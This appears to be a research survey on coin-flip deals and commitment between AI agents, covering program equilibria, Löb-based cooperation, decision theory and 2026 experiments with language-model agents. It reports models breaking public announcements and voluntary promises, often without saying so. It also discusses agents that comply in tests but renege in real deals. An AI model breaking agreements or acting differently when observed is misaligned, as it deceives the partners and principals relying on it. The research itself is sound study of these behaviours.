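If two copies of DupocBot meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this deadlock. If a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The formal system can verify this reasoning from the programs' text, so by the theorem it can prove that both cooperate. The programs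 find this proof and cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* extends the theorem to proof searches of limited length, which real computers could in principle complete.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof-checking language Lean to confirm that two DupocBots cooperate when *k* is large enough. It also shows that DupocBot defects against its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. That program cooperates with DupocBot, whatever the value of *k*. Two copies of it defect against each other when *k* is large, because by Löb's theorem they find a proof that both defect.

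The same method would work for Game A's coin. Each program would look for a proof that the other plays its part on both heads and tails, and would play y if it found none. The proof has to cover both results because, after heads, agent 1 learns nothing useful from a proof that agent 2 will accept a payoff of 6.

Some programs are harder to prove things about than others. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas a simulation only has to run it. Duclaux and colleagues found that even short programs can be difficult. Some programs cooperate only because their own search has failed, and to predict this, another program must prove that no short proof exists. Whether it can do so within its own limit depends on an unsolved problem in logic.

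None of these methods ensures that players will submit cooperative programs, since two programs that always play y are still an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues studied which equilibrium a population would reach if programs with higher payoffs became more common. They used eight programs and a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff. Every population they simulated ended in full cooperation. This result depends on an assumption about two matchups that they could not settle, but under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations still ended in full cooperation. A coin-flip deal might spread more slowly, since programs would have to agree on a coin as well as on cooperation.

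### Programs with something to hide

Fair odds often depend on private information. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's agents could improve their odds by lying about their goals. Two states that draw lots instead of fighting need to know each side's chance of winning a war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example, adapted from Slantchev and Tarar, in which country 1 offers to divide a territory with country 2 but doesn't know how strong country 2's army is. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer, and a strong country 2 goes to war. Country 2 could avoid war by letting inspectors in. But the inspectors would also find the army's weak point, which country 1 could then attack, so country 2 keeps them out.

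DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a commitment device that discloses information only to suitable partners. Country 2 lets the inspectors in only if country 1's device commits it to the agreed settlement and rules out the attack. A country with any other device learns nothing and faces punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that disclosures are verifiable, so a country can withhold the truth but can't misstate it. Under these conditions, the players can reach any feasible payoffs that give each of them, whatever its private information, at least what it could secure against the others' punishment. The agreed plan can be a lottery. In a coin-flip deal, these devices would let agents base the odds on their true worths without first revealing them to a partner that might exploit them.

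DiGiovanni and Clifton also build a program that does this by simulation. It is slightly exploitable because it sometimes discloses and cooperates without checking. If the largest payoff in the game is *u*, a cheat can gain at most *u*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), which is about 0.12 when *u* is 6 and ε is 0.01. A bigger problem is that a partner who reads the program's text may also read the private information stored in it. They suggest that the agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and can report only the information that their devices have agreed to release.

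### Dispositions that do the binding

Most agents have no text that others can read, but they may still have a settled disposition that others can recognise. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier compared two dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* always takes the action that maximises its own expected payoff. A *constrained maximiser* keeps mutually beneficial agreements with partners it expects to keep them too, and otherwise behaves like a straightforward maximiser. Gauthier argued that a rational agent would choose to be constrained if others could judge its disposition well enough. His argument requires only that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions imperfectly but better than by guessing.

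His method shows how good that judgement must be for Game A's toss. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other, and *q* the chance that one of them wrongly trusts a straightforward maximiser. Agents that both keep the deal expect 3, and agents without a deal get 1. A straightforward maximiser that a partner wrongly trusts expects 3.5, while the partner averages ½. The two dispositions are then worth

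$$U_C = 1 + 2rp - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r)q, \qquad U_S = 1 + \tfrac{5}{2}rq$$

so it is better to be constrained if

$$\frac{p}{q} > 1 + \frac{1}{4r}$$

If half the population is constrained, *p* must be more than 1.5 times *q*. For a deal to play (x1, x2), the same calculation gives a threshold of 4 + 1/*r*, so *p* would have to be more than six times *q*. The coin-flip deal tolerates more mistakes because a cheat gains less from it and a deceived partner loses less.

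This is a reason to acquire the disposition before the toss, but it doesn't settle whether an agent that has lost should act on it. Gauthier's later view suggests that the agent shouldn't. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he argued that an agent should carry out a commitment only if it can still expect to do better than if it had never made the commitment. He used this test to explain why it would be irrational to carry out a threat that had failed to deter. An agent that has lost Game A's toss fails the test, because it gets 0 by complying and would have got 1 without the deal. An agent that agreed to play (x1, x2) passes, because it gets 2 by complying and would have got 1 otherwise.

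Edward McClennen's *resolute chooser* would comply. *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) compares it with a *sophisticated chooser*, which predicts what it will want later and rejects any plan it would abandon. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would renege after heads, so it can't make a credible promise in Game A and ends up with 1. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and follows it because of that earlier decision. McClennen argued that resolute agents do better by their own standards, since they can carry out valuable plans without spending resources on outside devices to bind them.

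The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* in 2009. An updateless agent works out which *policy*, a complete list of what to do in each situation, has the highest expected payoff given what it believed before it observed anything. It then follows that policy, even if it hadn't considered the situation or decided what to do beforehand.

Being updateless isn't enough to make an agent keep the deal in Game A. If agent 2 will follow the coin whatever agent 1's policy is, agent 1's best policy is to play y1 on both results, which is worth 3.5. An updateless agent 1 complies only if its policy affects what agent 2 does, for example because agent 2 can predict it. In that case, complying is worth 3 and reneging is worth 1.

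### Paying after a lost toss

*Counterfactual mugging*, a thought experiment Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, isolates the point on which these views differ. A very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid $100 on tails. The coin lands tails. The predictor, which you will never meet again, now explains all this to you for the first time and asks for $100.

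A policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But the coin has already landed, so paying now would only leave you $100 poorer.

The best argument for paying is that seeing tails doesn't change the value of the policy, because the $4,950 already took that possibility into account. If you had known about the deal before the toss, you would gladly have bound yourself to pay, and would even have spent $4,000 on a way to do so. An agent that pays without being bound gets the same benefit without that expense, while an agent that would otherwise refuse needs advance warning and a way to bind itself.

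The best argument for refusing is that a disposition can be useful even if not every action it leads to is rational. Derek Parfit made this point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a man facing an armed robber. The man would be wise to take a drug that made him temporarily irrational, because threats would then have no effect on him, but what he did while drugged would still be irrational. Likewise, it may have been lucky for someone to be the kind of person who pays, but paying the $100 now gains them nothing. An updateless agent also needs a principled way to choose which earlier state of ignorance to reason from. Suppose the predictor had used the ten-thousandth digit of π instead of a coin. You might once have thought odd and even equally likely, but you could now calculate that the digit was always going to count against you.

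Game A has the same structure, with each agent acting as the other's predictor. If the coin lands heads, agent 1 gives up 1 by complying. If it lands tails, agent 1 gets 6 instead of 1, a gain of 5, but only if agent 2 expects that it would have complied on heads. A policy of complying is therefore worth ½ × 5 − ½ × 1 = 2 more than having no deal (3 instead of 1).

| View | Pays the predictor | Keeps Game A's deal after losing |
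|---|---|---|
| Best action given what the agent now knows | No | No |
| Gauthier's later test | No | No |
| Resolute choice | Only if it had already planned to | Yes |
| Updateless decision theory | Yes | Yes, if its partner could predict its policy |

A resolute agent may treat the two cases differently because a coin-flip deal begins with an actual agreement. The parties have considered the gamble and accepted it, so it is clear how far back to go when choosing the moment to judge from. This does not answer the objection that complying no longer benefits the loser.

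Someone who accepts that objection can still want the coin-flip deal, because both sides agree that before the toss it is better to be an agent that will pay. Those who defend refusing to pay after the toss recommend submitting a binding program or hiring a lawyer before the coin lands. The dispute therefore matters most when agents cannot bind themselves in these ways.

### What the other side can verify

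A disposition to comply helps in Game A only if the partner can detect it before the toss. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general limit for programs that receive only partial information about each other. If a player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes any action the player likes, the only outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In Game A, the only such outcome is (y1, y2).

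Testing an agent's behaviour helps only if the agent can't distinguish the test from a real deal. Otherwise it would comply in every test and renege in the real deal. Cooper and colleagues' imaginary rounds work because the programs can't tell them from real ones. Past behaviour in real coin-flip deals is also limited evidence. In Game A, an agent has a reason to renege only when it loses the toss, so only its losses show whether it keeps agreements.

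DiGiovanni and Clifton note that an agent that shares its program must also show that the program governs its behaviour. They also doubt that independently trained neural networks will be able to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

### Commitments that clash

Agents that can bind themselves may commit to different deals. Suppose each agent in Game A submits one of two programs. An *insistent* program accepts only a coin that gives its own side a ¾ chance of winning. A *flexible* program accepts an insistent program's coin, and tosses a fair coin with another flexible program. If both programs are insistent, there is no deal.

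| | Agent 2 flexible | Agent 2 insistent |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 flexible** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 4.5 |
| **Agent 1 insistent** | 4.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Two flexible programs are not an equilibrium, because either agent would gain 1.5 by insisting. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent insists three-quarters of the time, so they fail to make a deal in 9 cases out of 16, and each expects 1.875 instead of 3. Each agent can verify the other's program perfectly, but only after both have chosen their programs.

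*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes a similar failure between two AI assistants arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each principal expects the other's program to give way to a firm demand, so each submits a program that always demands the slot that principal prefers, and the meeting never happens.

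Their remedy is a program that can renegotiate. It contains a default program, such as one that always demands the first slot, and works out what would happen if both defaults ran. If the result is wasteful and both programs name the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults. In the meeting example, both could name the third slot as the replacement for no meeting. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to do worse by adding this option, provided the player is certain that the other side will respond to the new program as it would have to the default alone.

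In Game A, two insistent programs could name a fair coin as their replacement for no deal. Each would then get 3 instead of 1 when they clashed. This would make insisting the better choice whatever the other agent did, so both would insist and end up with the fair coin. But each agent might name a coin weighted in its own favour, which would restart the original dispute.

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program list a set of improvements it would accept and adjust that list in response to the other program's list. If the two lists overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. Under further assumptions about what players believe, they show that each player is willing to list enough outcomes to guarantee itself the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, this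 payoff is 1 for each principal, so the meeting takes place.

The guarantee is weak for coin-flip deals. In Game B, it assures each agent a payoff of 1, which is better than the 0 they get when each insists on its favourite equilibrium, but far below the 3 from a fair toss. In Game A, an agent's lowest payoff in an efficient outcome is 0, which it gets when it always gives way to the other. Either agent can already secure 1 by playing y, so the guarantee adds nothing, and the agents still have to agree on the coin.

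## Experiments with contracts between AI agents

There is no proof that a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will keep an agreement, so researchers have to test it. In four studies from 2026, models played games in which they could exchange messages, repeat the game, hire a mediator or sign contracts. None of the studies tested a coin-flip deal, but they show how often models keep promises that nothing enforces and how much an enforcer helps.

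### Models without an enforcer

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models released in 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without a reasoning step. They instructed each model to maximise its own points in four games where everyone does better if all cooperate, but selfish players will not cooperate.

One game was a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, both receive the lower price, plus 2 for the seller who named it and minus 2 for the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, three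 players choose whether to pay into a pool, which grows by half before they share it equally.

When the models played once with no help, nearly all of them defected, most of them every time. Their average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma was 1.10. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, often cooperated. It did so in about half of its choices in three of the games and a fifth in the public goods game. Models that don't reason before they answer defected too, although earlier studies had linked selfish play to models that do.

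In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models publicly announced what they would do, saw the other players' announcements, and then chose privately. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. In games with only two actions, when a model could gain by departing from its announcement, it did so more than 70% of the time.

The 56.6% figure is a poor guide to how often a model would break a deal it had agreed to, because Shi and colleagues wrote the announcements themselves and used every possible combination, including ones no sensible group would agree on. For example, if all the players announce that they will go to a bar that is pleasant only when fewer than half of them go, a player that stays home breaks its word without hurting anyone. The figure for cases where a player could profit by breaking its word is more relevant, because the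 loser of Game A's coin toss is in that position.

Most of the models usually broke their announcements without mentioning it. Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements and score how much awareness of the breach it showed. They conclude that the behaviour looks more like unreflective pursuit of points than deliberate deceit. But a model that never made the announcement may also have seen no reason to mention breaking it.

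Messages that models write themselves can greatly change how they play, at least for small models in repeated games. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) paired copies of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for ten rounds of four different games. In half of the matches, the players exchanged one-sentence messages before each round. Players changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. They also cooperated more and earned more when they exchanged messages.

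A public coin could have raised some of the models' scores in the matches without messages. In the game Snowdrift, each player gets 3 if both give way and 0 if neither does. If only one gives way, it gets 1 and the other gets 5. In 583 of 600 matches between copies of the model Qwen 2.5 7B, both players changed their action every round. In 88% of those 583 matches, they moved in step, both giving way in one round and neither in the next, which averages 1.5 each. Taking turns would have averaged 3 each. A public coin that picked who gives way would also have given each player 3 on average, and the player picked would have had no reason to renege, since giving way earns 1 and refusing earns 0.

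The players could even have made such a coin themselves by using their messages for a jointly controlled lottery, since Lorè and colleagues revealed the two messages of each round at the same time. The researchers did not suggest this to the players.

### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues then changed their four games in ways that allow selfish players to cooperate. Under *repetition*, a model played the same partner each round, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Under *reputation*, it met a new partner every round and saw that partner's recent history. In one version it also saw the histories of the partner's earlier partners.

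The other two changes involved an enforcer. A *mediator* played for any model that delegated its move, following a published rule that depended on how many models had delegated. A *contract* attached a payment to each action and took effect only if every player signed. In both cases, every model proposed a design, the models voted, and they played under the winning design.

| | Average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Share of the gain from full cooperation, all four games | The same share after adaptation |
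|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.10 | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 1.77 | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 1.41 | 32% | – |
| Reputation, longer histories | 1.36 | 23% | – |
| Mediator | 1.83 | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 1.84 | 80% | 100% |

In the two right-hand columns, 0% means the models earned what they would if everyone defected, and 100% means they earned what they would under full cooperation. The last column comes from a simulation in which models with higher payoffs became more common. In the unmodified games, this selection removed the little cooperation there was. With a contract, a mediator or a regular partner, it favoured models that cooperated with one another. Tewolde and colleagues could not run the simulation for reputation, where partners keep changing.

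The models cooperated much less with changing partners than with a regular one. In the traveller's dilemma, reputation did not help. The models averaged about 2.1, compared with 2.2 when they played once. They also cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. If they treated coin-flip deals in the same way, an agent that accepted its losses would earn little trust from new partners.

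Repetition worked about equally well in the prisoner's dilemma whether the chance of another round was 70%, 80% or 90%. That fits the theory, because mutual cooperation in this game needs a chance of only 50%. Under reputation, the models tended to cooperate less when another round was more likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The averaging method may explain part of this. Tewolde and colleagues weighted each round by the chance of reaching it, so a lower chance of another round gives more weight to the early rounds, before partners have had much time to defect on each other.

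### Designs that the models proposed

A mediator or contract helps only if its terms make cooperation worthwhile, and the models were fairly good at writing such terms. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the mediators they proposed made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games, mostly because GPT-4o and one other model in each game designed weak mediators.

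Many of the contracts met a stricter test, which requires cooperating to be at least as good as any other action no matter what the other players do. 94% passed it in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. In the harder trust game, Claude's contracts made cooperation stable 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models.

Voting removed many of the bad designs. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and players then signed the winning contract even more often. They were less reliable with mediators, because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a good mediator. This is the main reason contracts did better than mediators before adaptation.

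A model that misjudges an enforced contract can end up with less than it could have guaranteed itself by refusing to sign. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 under contracts, although any player can secure at least 1 by refusing to sign and keeping its money. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would get from full cooperation. Both averages have wide margins of error, but they suggest that some contracts moved points from one model to another as well as encouraging cooperation.

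### Why these games have no coin

In an appendix, Tewolde and colleagues explain why they left out correlation devices, which recommend actions to players based on a random draw. Such a device cannot help in a social dilemma because defecting remains the better choice whatever the device recommends, as in Game A.

The argument doesn't apply when something enforces the result of the draw, so the experiments could have combined a coin with a mediator or a contract. But a coin would not have helped in these four games. No joint action has a higher total payoff than full cooperation, so no lottery can give every player more than that. Game A is different because each of its two lopsided results has a higher total payoff than mutual restraint.

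The mediators in *CoopEval* could not have carried out Game A's toss, because each had to play the same action for every player that delegated to it. A mediator could therefore arrange (x1, x2) but never (x1, y2). The theorem behind the study shows that each mechanism can sustain any fixed joint action that gives every player a higher payoff than some Nash equilibrium does. For repetition, another round must be likely enough, and for reputation, players must see full histories. In Game A, the theorem covers mutual restraint but not the toss, because each result of the toss leaves one agent with 0.

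### Paying the loser

The contracts in *CoopEval* work by side payments. They leave the players free to choose any action but change what each action is worth. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's agents tossed coins because they had no money, and these contracts show what money can do instead. Suppose a contract for Game A requires any agent that plays y to pay the other 3:

| | Agent 2 plays x2 | Agent 2 plays y2 |
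|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays x1** | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |
| **Agent 1 plays y1** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |

Each agent now wants to do the opposite of the other, and the one that gives way gets 3 instead of 0. The agents can still use a coin to decide who gives way. If they randomise separately, each expects 7/3 in equilibrium, but with a public coin each gets 3 for certain, and neither has a reason to ignore the result.

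Any payment from 1 to 4 makes the toss self-enforcing. If the payment is below 1, the loser would rather play y too. If it is above 4, the winner would rather play x and pay nothing. The payment itself still needs an enforcer, because under the contract it is the winner, not the loser, who is tempted to renege and keep all 6.

Payment is not always possible. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item to which its owner is emotionally attached, which would not have the same value for the other side. They also cite Jackson and Wilkie (2005), who showed that players in a prisoner's dilemma do not reach cooperation if each can promise payments without the other's agreement. Later work therefore had players offer payments in small steps, or required everyone to accept a contract before it took effect.

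Researchers tried such contracts on simpler learning programs before they tried them on language models. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen, Damani and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) studies them in programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. According to Tewolde and colleagues, some forms of contract in that work rule out every equilibrium that wastes part of the possible total reward, but may divide the total very unequally. Yocum and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to the video game Minecraft. In this line of work, the researchers fixed the form of the contract, and the agents bargained over a number in it.

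### Contracts in code and in plain language

Language models can also negotiate the terms of a contract in conversation. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* with a two-player board game. Both players start in one corner of a 16-square board and try to reach the opposite corner. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of that square's colour. One player has almost only red chips and the other almost only blue ones, so they often need each other's help. Reaching the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and failing to reach it earns nothing.

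In the main version, the players could not swap chips directly. They could only promise to spend chips on some of each other's later moves, and each could refuse when the time came. A player that kept a promise gave up a chip worth 5 points, but a player that refused might cause its partner to lose everything. The models were instructed to be selfish and to help only if they would gain from it.

Before the first move, the players could also negotiate one of three kinds of contract, depending on the experiment:

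- In a *tile contract*, they agreed which squares each would pay for. Another model turned the agreement into a short piece of structured data, and the game then moved the chips automatically. A player that had run out of the promised chips scored zero.
- In a *points contract*, each agreed to hand over up to 20 points if it reached the goal. The game deducted these at the end.
- In a *plain-language contract*, the players also agreed on squares, but nobody converted the terms into data. A judge, also a language model, reread the whole negotiation at every move and decided whether the agreement covered it.

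Wyse and colleagues ran six models, each against a copy of itself, on 80 boards:

| | Both players reached the goal | Share of the highest possible joint score | Voluntary promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 60% | 77% | 32% |
| Tile contract | 79% | 89% | 29% |
| Points contract | 62% | 78% | 30% |
| Plain-language contract | 57% | 75% | 33% |

The contracts hardly changed how often models broke their voluntary promises. Tile contracts helped by making players less reliant on these promises. Players made 38% fewer of them because the game now enforced the most important transfers. Some of the broken promises may have been accidents, because the count includes players that had run out of the right chips.

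Models varied widely around this average. Without a contract, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% of its promises, GPT-4.1 broke 23% and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%. When Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with each of the other two models on boards where the players needed each other, Haiku kept all 81 of its promises and Qwen kept 6 of 133. In the games with Qwen, GPT-4.1 averaged 0 points when it moved first and 3.2 when it moved second. With a tile contract, those averages rose to 54 and 48.5.

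On some boards, one player controlled both squares next to the goal. Once that player had secured its own route, it no longer needed its partner, like an agent that has lost a toss and has nothing more to gain from the deal. Without a contract, players in this position broke 30% of the promises that would have let their partner through. With a points contract, which could pay them if the partner finished, they broke 21%. Under the game's rules, any payment above 5 points would have made it worthwhile to give up one last chip.

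Plain-language contracts did worst on the boards where each player needed the other. Both players reached the goal in 46% of those games with a plain-language contract, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with a tile contract. The two kinds of contract covered a similar number of squares, and neither usually covered enough to finish. But players with a plain-language contract made fewer of the extra arrangements they still needed. When they declined to trade, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under tile contracts.

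Wyse and colleagues take this as a sign that the models relied too heavily on having a contract and so did not pursue further trades. They found only three mistakes in 1,155 moves that the judge had approved. But checking approved moves could not reveal those the judge had wrongly refused to cover, and such refusals might also have kept players from the goal.

The gains from tile contracts went mainly to players in a weak position. On boards where only one player could finish alone, the weaker player scored 68% more with a tile contract than without one, while the stronger player did no better. In only 6% of those games did both players score more than they could have without any interaction. A stronger player that foresaw this would have had little reason to sign.

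### What a test of a coin-flip deal would need

The four studies cover enforced and voluntary agreements, but none gives the agents a shared coin.

| Study | Shared coin | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | No | Chosen under repetition and reputation; a mediator acts for those who delegate; contracts enforce payments but leave actions free |
| Shi and colleagues | No | Chosen |
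| Lorè and colleagues | No, though players could have made one from their messages | Chosen |
| Wyse and colleagues | No | Chosen for promises, enforced for contracts |

Game A would be a suitable test. Two models would read the payoffs, with neutral names for the actions, and each would say whether it accepts the coin-flip deal. If both accept, the software would toss a coin and show them the result. Each would then choose x or y in private and could ignore the coin. Every game has one loser, so 200 games would give 200 decisions by losers, enough to estimate a model's compliance rate to within about 7 percentage points.

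Suppose losers comply with probability *c* and winners always play y. The loser then expects 1 − *c* and the winner 1 + 5*c*, so an agent that is equally likely to be either expects

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - c) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 5c) = 1 + 2c$$

Purely self-interested losers would never comply, so the deal would be worth 1 to each agent. If losers complied more than half the time, the deal would be worth more than mutual restraint, which gives each agent 2.

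A low rate of compliance could also mean that the models misunderstood the coin toss. To check this, the same models should play Game B with a toss between its two equilibria, where complying is the loser's best choice. In another version of Game A, the software would carry out the result automatically. If models accepted this deal but rejected it when the loser was free to renege, that would suggest they foresaw that the loser might do so.

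Some models should also write down a complete plan before the toss and then choose again after seeing the result, to show when they decide to break the deal. A model that plans to play y on both heads and tails never meant to keep the deal. One that plans to comply but changes its mind after losing has the problem that resolute choice is meant to solve.

The experiment could then vary the loser's reasons to comply. Changing the payoff for (y1, y2) from 1 to 0.1 would make the loser's gain from reneging much smaller, and changing it to 1.9 would make the gain much larger, while the toss would still be worth 3. In the original game, a deposit of 1.5 should deter a self-interested loser from reneging, but a deposit of 0.5 should not. In repeated play, the deal should hold with a 50% chance of another round but not with a 20% chance, since the threshold is one in three.

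Finally, experimenters could charge the agents a fee to enter the deal. A risk-neutral agent that expects losers to comply with probability *c* should pay up to 2*c*, because it would get 1 without the deal. The fees models accept would show how much they trust each other to accept a loss. Their actions after the toss cannot show this, because the winner does best to play y whether or not it expects the loser to comply.
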